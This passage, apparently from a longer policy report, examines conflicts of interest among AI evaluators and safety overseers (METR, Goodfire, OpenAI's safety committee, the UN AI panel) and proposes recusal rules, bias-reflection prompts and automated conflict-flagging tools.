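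Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluators *simultaneously* work for the developer, so someone who left last month, or who has an offer for next month, can truthfully answer no. He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about the previous 48 months. He cites a person who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another person had advised OpenAI and later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of an OpenAI model.

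He is right about the checklist, but the standard as a whole is less permissive, because its general clause on relevant conflicts could easily cover job talks. In its November assessment, METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, and readers learned about the job talks because METR chose to disclose them separately. An evaluator who wanted to keep working could just as easily decide that an early conversation about a job was not "relevant", and Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that the evaluator might believe it. Specific questions about jobs in the past four years and any current job talks would leave less room for this.

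It is also doubtful whether disclosure was enough. American federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. A similar rule would have taken the METR evaluator off the assessment of Anthropic, or at least made METR explain why nobody else could do the work. Job talks would normally push an evaluator towards a favourable assessment. METR still concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, but nobody can know whether the report would have been harsher without the talks.

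AEF-1 forbids the developer under review from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI took it on as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify the firm. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

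This case worries me less than the job talks do, because Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was already public when OpenAI chose the company. A rival's stake would push Goodfire towards overstating risks, and OpenAI has good reason to complain about an unfair finding. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* counted Goodfire among four good choices, though he thought OpenAI had fallen short of its promise of employee-like access. The danger would be greater if a regulator relied on Goodfire's work to restrict OpenAI.

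The specific questions in AEF-1 leave out some close relatives. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his sister his shares in a developer before assessing it, and says that nothing on the checklist would catch this. The general clause might, if the evaluator thought the gift was relevant. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares evaluators with accountants, who would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges thinks that METR might have to withdraw if it had to meet that standard, and suggests that it pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR has gone further than the checklist in at least one evaluation by disclosing close personal relationships with AI company staff.

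Publishing the names of staff members' former partners would be uncomfortable, so an evaluator could instead give these details to one person who is not working on the assessment and who decides whether anyone should withdraw. The evaluator would then state in the report that some staff had close personal ties to the developer, and explain what it did about them.

### When everyone in the organisation has the same stake

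Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. Anthropic's system shows how much a developer can offer or withhold. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with access much like an employee's. SecureBio is in the lowest, but Anthropic said it would consider giving the evaluator more access and more freedom to publish after SecureBio finishes its current review of part of Anthropic's risk report.

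Anthropic may just want to see how the work goes before trusting SecureBio with more secrets. Even so, SecureBio's future access depends on the company whose report it is judging. Recusal can't help, because everyone at SecureBio benefits if the relationship goes well. Disclosure makes readers aware of the problem, but Anthropic still controls access.

In its September letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. That would prevent the most obvious punishments, but a developer could still decline to invite an evaluator back. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. To remove the evaluator's incentive to please the developer, someone other than the developer would have to decide who gets access, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

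Donors raise a similar problem, since the whole organisation depends on them. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's ban on donations from frontier developers' employees doesn't cover investors. Gyges traces money from investors in Anthropic to a charity, then to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which gave METR a $10 million grant. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would end up at METR but admits to having no proof.

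Almost any large fortune includes shares in technology companies, so a disclosure rule needs a cutoff. A workable rule might require evaluators to disclose whether any donor who gives more than a tenth of their budget, or that donor's main funder, has a large investment in a frontier developer. This would cover the most important sources of dependence without requiring anyone to trace every dollar.

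Bak-Coleman expected the reply that rich donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he is criticising the structure, whatever the individuals have done, and asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for pollution checks. The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, but a map of connections doesn't show how biased anyone's findings are. It would look much the same whether the evaluators were too soft on developers or too alarmed by them, and many of the charities on it exist because their donors fear AI.

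### Two committees

In May 2024 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee, gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes, and made the chief executive, Sam Altman, a member. Altman was therefore helping to review work he was responsible for. If the committee had advised delaying a product, he would also have been among those who had to explain the delay to investors.

The arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into an independent body, chaired by a university professor and without Altman. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. When OpenAI converted to a more conventional company in October 2025, the committee kept that power and became part of the nonprofit that oversees the business. It was still in place in September 2026.

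Taking Altman off the committee removed the most obvious conflict, but its members were still OpenAI directors, and at the time of the conversion almost all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. As part of the conversion, OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The agreement gives directors a clear duty and would help a court or an attorney general enforce it, but it can't stop a director from sincerely judging a model safe because delaying it would be awkward.

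The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. No more than two of its forty members may share a nationality or an employer. This limits the influence of any one country or company, but it doesn't show whether several members own shares in the same developer. In 2026, critics objected that the UN had not published members' interests.

If members declare their interests privately, officials can keep someone out of a discussion, but readers of the panel's report can't tell whether they did. Publishing these declarations would let outsiders look for patterns, such as a chapter on job losses written mainly by people with company ties, but it might also put off some good candidates. The UN could publish only the type and rough size of each interest, such as "shares in an AI developer, over $10,000".

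### The shortage of independent experts

The main objection to strict recusal is that too few qualified people would be left. Anyone who knows enough to judge a frontier model has probably worked for a developer, taken its money or asked for its help. Gyges mentions that METR had only about 35 employees in September 2026. The FDA had similar trouble filling panel seats after Congress restricted waivers for conflicted members in 2007, and Congress relaxed the rules in 2012.

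The size of the shortage depends on how the rule defines a conflict. Suppose 30 people can judge whether a certain filter works, and 20 of them have worked for a developer in the past four years, four at each of five companies. Excluding anyone with a recent tie to any developer leaves ten people, while excluding only those with a tie to the company under review leaves 26. The narrower rule admits people with ties to rival companies, who may be inclined to overstate the risks, but a panel can include people with ties to several companies. Pham-Kanter's results give some reason to think such a panel would be less risky than one whose members all had ties to the company under review.

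As a compromise, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let medical guideline panellists with a conflict of interest join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the conflict affects. According to Bak-Coleman, conflicts include ties to any company whose product competes with one discussed in the guideline.

Letting a conflicted expert speak but not vote lets the panel use the expert's knowledge without removing the expert's influence. If the person who knows most about a model's safeguards spends an hour explaining that they are sound, taking away that person's vote on a panel of thirteen may make little difference. To reduce the problem, the voting members could write down their estimates first, then question the expert, who would leave the room before they revised their estimates. If all the estimates moved the same way, the panel could ask whether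 the expert had told them something new or just been persuasive.

When every available judge has a conflict, courts can apply the *rule of necessity*, which allows a judge with a personal interest to hear the case. The US Supreme Court traced the rule back to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case in which he was a party because no other judge could be appointed. The Court relied on the rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over federal judges' pay in which every federal judge had a stake. The justices ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute and against them on the other two.

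An AI institute could adopt the rule if it also adopted the condition that nobody else can do the job. It would have to record whom it had asked, publish the conflict, and limit the conflicted person to questions nobody else could answer. Someone outside the project should check that the search was genuine, because a person who wants to keep a colleague on the team is badly placed to judge whether that colleague is irreplaceable.

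The condition would often be harder to meet in AI than in *Will*. Every federal judge had a stake in federal judges' pay, but an institute can train new evaluators, hire from fields such as aviation safety, or pay a specialist to repeat one test. Developers also affect how many qualified evaluators there are, because people learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by having access to them. A company that gives deep access to only a few organisations and then argues that nobody else is qualified to judge its models has helped create the shortage.

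## Prompts that ask overseers to reflect on their own bias

An institute that can't find an unconflicted expert may have to rely on one with a conflict, but it can at least ask that expert some questions first. A *reflection prompt* is a question that makes overseers examine their own stakes or reasoning before they reach a conclusion. It excludes nobody, takes a few minutes, and can address habits of thought that a register of interests would not list. However, it relies on people who may be biased to notice their own bias.

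### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight well-known biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students may have some grounds for thinking they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students also rated themselves as less biased, though the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85).

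The students rated themselves slightly more prone than their classmates to putting off work, fearing public speaking and underestimating how long a project would take, though that difference could have been chance. People find out about these failings, at the latest when a deadline passes, but they get no similar reminder when they have accepted a convenient argument too easily.

Hearing about a bias didn't help people much in recognizing it in themselves. In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and the researchers asked them whether objective measures would agree with their ratings. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly. Even if 45 of the 91, about half, really were better than average,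 at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves, far more than the 19 who admitted it.

The researchers also gave 20 pairs of strangers a fake test of social intelligence and told one person in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the person with the good score thought the test was more valid. The researchers then described this tendency and showed everyone both sets of ratings. People in those 15 pairs rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57.

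Pronin (2007) later attributed the blind spot partly to people looking inward for evidence of their own bias, even though bias usually works without their noticing. People also assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. An overseer who owns shares in a developer can examine her motives, find no wish to mislead anybody, and honestly report that she is impartial.

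### Five things a prompt can ask for

Reflection prompts differ in what they make the overseer produce, and in whether anyone else can check it.

| The prompt asks the overseer to | What the overseer produces | Can anyone else check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Be objective | A good intention | No |
| List their stakes | Facts about shares, jobs, friends and past statements | Mostly |
| Argue the opposite | Reasons for another conclusion | Yes, on their merits |
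| Name the weaknesses in their own case | Specific faults in the tests or the reasoning | Yes |
| Imagine a stranger reading the full record | A prediction about someone else's trust | Yes, by asking a stranger |

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for reducing bias in two experiments with 150 participants. In one experiment, people with firm views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Readers usually find more fault with a study that contradicts their views. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite. The second instruction reduced the bias more, and it also did so in the other experiment, where people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

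The likely reason is that people who want to be fair already think they are being fair, so an instruction to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Imagining the opposite result gives them a specific task, and they may notice a flaw they had excused or a strength they had ignored.

Experts can benefit too. People's estimates tend to stay close to any number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by such a number if they first listed arguments against it. A board that reads a developer's risk estimate of 2% before making its own could list arguments against that estimate, though it would be simpler to hide it until the board had written down its own.

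### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

The lawsuit experiments described earlier are the best evidence that a prompt can change what partisans do as well as what they write. Twenty-three pairs of business students did an exercise to reduce their bias after learning their roles and reading the case. They read a short warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are surprised by the judge's ruling, followed by the instruction "please list the weaknesses in your own case." Nobody on the other side saw the list.

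Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs that did not do the exercise. The plaintiff's guess about the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by $4,676 on average, compared with $21,783 in the pairs without the exercise. The exercise also halved the legal fees.

The exercise stopped the two sides' guesses from leaning in opposite directions, but it didn't make individual pairs agree. Babcock and colleagues' standard errors imply that the gap between partners had a standard deviation across pairs of about $29,000 after the exercise and about $20,000 without it. So the exercise reduced bias, but with so few pairs there is no sign that it reduced noise. A small average gap also doesn't show that anyone's guess moved closer to the judge's actual award.

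The benefit may also turn out smaller than it first appeared, because the bias was much smaller when other researchers repeated the 1995 experiment. Unlike a litigant, a safety reviewer may not think she has a case, so the prompt has to ask about the conclusion she currently favours.

In related experiments, the researchers told disputants about the bias, but this had no effect on their guesses or on whether they settled. Disputants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves, much like Pronin's students. Babcock and her co-authors add that earlier attempts to reduce other biases by describing them, or by telling people to work harder, had also failed, while asking people for reasons against their own view had reduced several of them.

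Awareness of bias could do harm on a safety team, because a reviewer who has just had training on bias may use it to dismiss a colleague's objection as biased.

### A legal duty to be aware

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who supervise those systems to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. High-risk systems include some that officials use in education, asylum and criminal cases.

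These supervisors watch a system in daily use and don't decide whether to release it. But overseers who help make that decision also rely on AI, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the Hugging Face incident.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and they could not find out from the drafting history why it names no others. The omission matters because some people distrust automated advice even when it is good, and a supervisor who has heard only about relying on it too much may start rejecting sound results.

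They also object that the Act puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The company that provides the system has to make awareness possible, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it, where managers decide how many cases a supervisor must get through in an hour. The duty is also hard to enforce, because to prove that automation bias distorted a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased supervisor would have decided, and often nobody knows that.

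Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and users responsible. In an experiment on this bias published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people relied on automation less blindly when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

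### When people check an AI's answers

An overseer who reads an AI agent's analysis before looking for mistakes in it may suffer from *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a form of considering the opposite in this setting. They asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could discuss it with an AI model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

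The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Participants who read them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the AI alone. But the arguments did help on the questions the AI got wrong. They seem to have made people less deferential in general, because participants who read them moved less towards the AI's answer. Those participants also gave less accurate probabilities, as measured by the Brier score.

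A prompt that makes people more sceptical will therefore help or hurt depending on how often what they are checking is wrong. Suppose it leads reviewers to catch 15 more of every 100 mistaken safety reports, but also to reject 5 more of every 100 sound ones. If a quarter of the reports are mistaken, the prompt prevents as many errors as it causes. If only a tenth are mistaken, then for every 100 reports, reviewers catch 1.5 more mistaken ones and wrongly reject 4.5 more sound ones. The prompt might still be worth using, because approving a dangerous system can do much more harm than delaying a safe one, but someone should make that choice deliberately.

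In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each. Participants saw an AI's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer.

The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted it. That is a good reason only if they would probably have found a contradiction if the answer was wrong, and a layperson researching evidence law for 20 minutes probably wouldn't. The list of research questions didn't help either. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, about as often as if they had accepted every answer.

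These were amateurs checking a model from 2023. Specialists might search better, although newer models also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### METR's question to its staff

METR's conflict-of-interest policy asks staff to imagine an outsider's view, while the earlier prompts rely only on the overseer's own reasoning. According to Bak-Coleman, who quotes the policy, METR tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. Staff then consider whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of this.

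Listing potential conflicts avoids the worst of the blind spot, because people can write down a friendship or a job offer without deciding whether it has biased them. The judgement that follows is about how the facts would look to an outsider, and Pronin's experiments suggest that people see bias better from that perspective.

It also matters that the imagined reader has no connection to METR. Pronin and her co-authors found that students rated their parents, as well as themselves, as less biased than the average American. People may judge their colleagues just as generously. METR's six employees inside Anthropic will probably make friends there, so they should answer the question again for each new assessment.

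The weakness is that overseers still have to imagine the reader's reactions themselves. In Kunda's account, motivated reasoners already believe that their case would persuade a neutral observer, and someone who wants to stay on a project can easily imagine a reasonable person who wouldn't mind.

Research on accountability suggests how to strengthen the question. In a 1999 review of that research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded, like Kunda, that having to justify a judgement helps mainly when people know about it in advance and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they decided. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular answer.

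METR's imagined reader meets several of these conditions, since this person has no known position on AI, wants to know whether to trust the assessment, and has the full list of conflicts. But staff can't describe how they contributed until they have done the work, and by then they have conclusions to defend. METR could ask the question twice, once when it assigns people and again before it publishes. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed what happens when people expect to answer to somebody, so METR could also give the list to a real outsider, who can ask follow-up questions as an imagined reader can't.

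METR's question also measures trust, which is only loosely related to bias. Readers might lose confidence over something harmless or ignore something serious, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers apparently did when they saw authors' conflicts. So a staff member could correctly predict that readers wouldn't care about a conflict that had distorted the assessment. METR could find out how outsiders react by showing two groups of readers the same summary, listing the conflicts for only one group, and comparing how much each group trusts it.

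Bak-Coleman applies the question to METR itself and doubts that evaluators whose donors invest in AI companies would pass it. As worded, the question covers only the staff who work on an assessment, so it would never prompt anyone to list those donors. The same two-group comparison could settle whether the donors' ties would reduce a reasonable person's trust.

### Four prompts for a release review

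Suppose eight people are deciding, before a model's release, whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Each could answer four prompts in writing at different points in the review.

1. **Before opening the test results:** "How likely do you think it is that this model crosses the threshold? List any shares, jobs you have held or may take, friends and public statements that could bear on your answer." Pronin's students were readier to admit failings that leave visible traces, which is a reason to ask for facts instead of feelings. The estimate lets others see how far the evidence moved the reviewer. None of the experiments above shows that listing one's stakes makes a judgement less biased, so the list is mainly for other people to use.

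2. **While reading each test:** "Would you rate this test's methods the same way if the result had been the opposite?" This is close to the instruction that Lord and colleagues tested, and it has the most direct support, although their participants were reading about the death penalty. It works against reassurance and alarm equally.

3. **Before recording a conclusion:** "Which conclusion do you favour now? List the weaknesses in the case for it, and say what you would expect to see if it were wrong." The lawsuit experiment supports asking for weaknesses, and the study of anchoring suggests that experts can benefit from arguing against a figure. Recchia's results are a warning that reviewers may also start doubting sound conclusions, so they should write down their estimates both before and after they answer.

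4. **Before signing:** "If we published your answer to prompt 1 in full, would a reasonable outsider have materially less trust in your conclusion?" Someone outside the team should get the same list and answer separately, without seeing the reviewer's reply. The support comes from the pairs who saw more bias in their partners than in themselves, and from Lerner and Tetlock's review. It is indirect, because those studies didn't test METR's question itself. If the outsider says yes, the team has to consider recusal.

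Every reviewer should answer all four prompts, whether they lean toward release or delay. Giving the prompts only to reviewers who want to delay would repeat the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6.

A company could test the prompts during a noise audit by giving each file to some reviewers with the prompts and to others without them. The files would include seeded cases, some safe and some dangerous, so the company could count how many more dangerous systems reviewers caught, and how many more safe ones they rejected, with the prompts than without them.

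### Box-ticking and false reassurance

By the tenth release, reviewers may answer these prompts from memory. A reviewer who has to name a weakness can always write that more testing would have been useful, which is true of any review. A useful answer might be that the testers tried to get past the filter only in English, although the model is fluent in Hindi, because someone could check that and run the missing test.

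Recchia and his co-authors suspect that some participants followed the AI's list of research questions mechanically instead of thinking critically about its answer. Experts judged that, for the problems the AI had got wrong, only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. A company that has an AI model write its reflection prompts, or draft answers to them, could run into the same difficulties.

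Box-ticking is harder when somebody has to respond to the lists. If the chair of a review has to pick one weakness from each list and say what the team did about it, a vague answer becomes awkward to write. The chair can also check whether a reviewer's answers are copied from earlier reviews. It would be a mistake to punish people for naming serious weaknesses, for example by quoting their lists against them in a later dispute. In the lawsuit experiment, nobody on the other side saw the lists, so students were free to be candid. A reviewer who expects a journalist or a regulator to read her list will probably name only weaknesses she can answer.

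False reassurance is harder to prevent, because it can come from doing the exercise sincerely. Recchia's participants did try to check the AI's answers, yet they became more confident in the wrong ones. Similarly, a reviewer who spends ten minutes looking for her own bias and finds none may become surer of a distorted judgement. She may also feel that she has dealt with her conflict, as the advisers in the coin experiment may have felt once they knew the estimators would hear about their own conflicts.

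Readers can make the same mistake if a report mentions that every reviewer completed a bias exercise. They would learn more from the reviewers' estimates before and after prompt 3. Suppose eight reviewers each complete twenty reviews and none of the 160 estimates changes. The reviewers may have already considered the weaknesses, or they may have written the lists and ignored them. Their results on the seeded cases would help to show which explanation is right.

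## Automated flagging of conflicts and biased reasoning

*Automated flagging* means using software to mark possible conflicts of interest or biased reasoning for a human to review. Reflection prompts depend on overseers noticing their own conflicts and biases. Software could instead search records of an overseer's jobs and grants, analyse the reasons they give, or compare their judgements over several years.

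No developer, evaluator or public institute appears to have announced a system that automatically flags conflicts of interest or biased reasoning among the people who judge AI. The evidence on such systems comes from software that screens scientific papers, public spending and news articles, and from experiments on AI models doing similar work. A tool's findings depend on the material it can read.

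| What the tool reads | When it raises a flag | What it can't see | What the human reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of jobs, grants and shares | An overseer has an undeclared tie to the developer | Ties that nobody recorded | Is this the right person, and does the tie matter here? |
| The written reasons for a judgement | The argument omits or misstates evidence | Why the writer did so | Was there a good reason? |
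| Past judgements | Someone's answers lean one way more than chance would explain | Which particular answers are distorted | Does the lean persist on new cases? |

### Matching people to records

Suppose a public institute is choosing a panel to judge a developer's new model. It could check the candidates like this:

1. Staff enter each candidate's full name, employers and research profile, so that the software doesn't confuse two people with the same name.
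2. The software gathers published papers, companies' lists of grants and fellowships, CVs, and any public registers of directors or shareholders.
3. It searches them for the developer, its subsidiaries and its main investors, within a set period such as four years.
4. It compares the results with what the candidate declared under the institute's disclosure rules.
5. An official checks each mismatch against the original record and asks the candidate about it.

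Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, did something similar for 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and companies' award announcements for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or done research with their employees. They confirmed every job and grant by hand from another source. A tie counted if it fell within the three to five years that the journal's disclosure policy covered.

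They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles mentioned one anywhere in the text. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

A tie is weaker than a conflict of interest. The most common type of tie was past collaboration, and some researchers would not think that an old project with a Microsoft employee gave them a stake. Money from one company also counted as a tie when the article was about another company's platform, on the grounds that authors should disclose links to a competitor. The study is good evidence that authors didn't disclose ties that the journals' policies covered, but it doesn't show how many articles were biased.

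Among articles handled by an academic editor, about a third also had an editor with a recent industry tie, and none of the published articles disclosed it. Editors with industry ties sometimes handled papers by their own recent co-authors, but the researchers found no independent editor who did. Co-authorship records can therefore reveal some personal relationships as well as financial ones.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues used the CVs that many editors publish to estimate how much their search had missed. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the public data. If each year had an independent 14% chance of appearing, a search would have about a 36% chance (1 − 0.86³) of finding at least one year of funding for an editor who had three. The researchers add that public data can also miss shares, consulting, board seats and unconditional gifts.

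Matching software would easily find an AI overseer's old job at a developer, like the one Bak-Coleman raised against METR, but it would miss the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. It would also usually miss shares owned by a spouse or a sister. If the software finds nothing, officials should record that result and not describe the candidate as free of conflicts.

A simpler method can cover far more people but misses even more conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology. Its software searched the affiliations printed under the authors' names for company abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH" and names such as OpenAI. It found at least one industry author on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. It would have missed a professor with a large Google grant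 who listed only a university. Bosten and Kleinberg recommend requiring a statement of interests when a paper is submitted. These statements would also give matching software something to compare its results with.

Both studies looked only for ties to companies. A tool built the same way for an AI panel would flag a member with a Google grant but miss one whose salary came from a campaign to pause AI. The tool's list of organisations should include campaign groups and the foundations that fund them.

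The closest system in regular use is the European Commission's Arachne+ software, which checks public spending. According to the Commission's *What is ARACHNE?*, it scores projects, contracts and contractors for the risk of fraud and conflicts of interest involving EU money. *Arachne introduction and demo* (2025) specifies "No automatic decision", so an official has to follow up each score. From 2028, member states will have to supply data to Arachne+.

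Experience with the older version was mixed. In a survey by Interact (2022), a body that supports regional cooperation programmes in the EU, one programme said it had used Arachne until 2019 for yearly checks on conflicts in public contracts, then cut back, citing an "absence of results". There may have been few conflicts, or the software may have missed them. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Conflict of interest in EU cohesion and agricultural spending* (2023) that authorities still had gaps in detecting risky situations. In *Detection of Conflicts of Interests in Cohesion and Agricultural Spending Has Flaws*, Wahl (2023) explains that officials' declarations can be unreliable and that authorities sometimes lack the staff to cross-check them. An AI institute that bought matching software would still need people to follow up the mismatches.

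### Reading the argument

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed software that marks misleading passages as people read or write. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) calls this *rhetoric highlighting* and suggests five steps:

1. Split the text into its explicit and implied claims.
2. Fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, along with other background.
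3. Run classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular faults such as selective quotation, loaded language or misused statistics.
4. Estimate how serious each fault is.
5. Choose which ones to show, so that minor flags don't bury the important ones.

Suppose a safety reviewer writes that a model "gave novices no meaningful help". Flagging software could open the test report, find that six of ten novices had succeeded only with the model's help, and show the two passages side by side. A human could then correct the review without questioning anyone's motives.

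Forethought estimates that an hour's reading contains about 600 sentences. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per call, the software would process three million tokens, which would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds at late-2025 prices. That is too expensive for everyday reading but a very small expense when deciding whether to release a frontier model.

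Existing tools are much less accurate than such a decision requires. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights 23 persuasion techniques in news and other online text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found, was 41.8 out of 100 when its developers pooled all the techniques, and 23.7 when they gave rare techniques the same weight as common ones.

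*VIGIL* (Kang et al., 2026) presents a system that flags wording likely to trigger a reader's biases, such as emotional language and appeals to authority. Applied to risk judgements, a tool like this would probably flag warnings more often than reassurances, since "thousands could die" is more emotional than "we identified no significant concerns". It could do so even when the warning is accurate and the reassurance rests on one weak test. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) finds that reliably identifying how a text misleads requires context and evidence beyond the claim itself.

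Omissions are harder to spot than loaded words, because the reader has to know what the writer left out. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) developed a method for finding them, using 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court. They had language models summarise each decision from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. Other models then listed the facts in the full decision, labelled each as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checked which facts each summary included. The summaries tended to favour the assigned role, even when the models were told to be balanced.

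The same method could work on safety reviews. Suppose a test file contains 20 reassuring findings and 10 alarming ones, and a reviewer's report mentions 16 of the reassuring findings (80%) and 4 of the alarming ones (40%). That is a gap of 40 percentage points towards reassurance. This comparison would reveal the kind of slanted emphasis that Otzipka and Volbert found among psychologists who agreed on the overall rating. The reviewer may have had a good reason for the gap, such as all six omitted findings coming from a broken test, so someone should ask the reviewer before drawing a conclusion.

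A single bias score would be much less useful than a list of omissions. In a preliminary check, Cho and colleagues had a model score summaries from 0 to 10 for bias, based on the points they left out that a law blog's neutral summary included. Summaries written from the viewpoint of an impartial judge scored about 6.5, and those written for private lawyers scored only about half a point more. Most of the score evidently measured something other than taking sides, so a manager who saw "bias: 6.5 out of 10" beside a reviewer's name would probably misread it.

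### What language models notice about conflicts

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested whether language models could appraise scientific papers as well as specialists. Four models from Google and OpenAI answered a long questionnaire about each of 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Two of the models agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

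The models did less well on the questionnaire's questions about conflicts of interest. GPT-5 Nano described university funding as a potential concern. Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed out that the authors' private laboratories had contracts with the National Cancer Institute, an American government body, and said this might give them an indirect commercial interest. The contracts may be worth asking about. But a rule that counted university funding would flag a large share of academic science, and Rodwin's objection to counting strong opinions applies here too.

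In many cases the models, especially GPT-5 Nano, relied on the paper's own statement that its authors had no conflict. This is circular, because the statement omits any ties the authors didn't disclose, and authors in the social media study often left out industry ties. A model that reads only the text of an AI safety report would have the same problem, so it should also be given the results of a record search.

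The models also struggled to find contradictions in long documents. Human readers had found 13 contradictions across the papers. Given the full papers, two models found one of these and the other two found none. Given only the relevant passages, three of the models found 9 to 12. Software should therefore compare a safety report's claims with its evidence a few passages at a time, though someone has to decide which passages to compare.

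Models have been even worse at judging the strength of arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that the models it tested could not do this accurately, and *ArgBench* (2026) found substantial room for improvement on similar tasks. Both tested models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better.

No one can identify motivated reasoning from the text alone, because an unbiased reviewer might write the same paragraph. The software should therefore flag specific findings, such as "this report omits four of the six failed tests," without calling the report biased.

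### Looking for a lean in past judgements

A third sort of tool would automate the noise audits and forecast scoring described earlier:

1. The software collects an overseer's dated judgements.
2. It pairs each one with a later outcome, a repeated test or colleagues' independent estimates for the same case.
3. It calculates the average lean, and how often chance alone would produce one that large.
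4. A reviewer checks whether the overseer had unusual cases, then gives them new ones before acting on the result.

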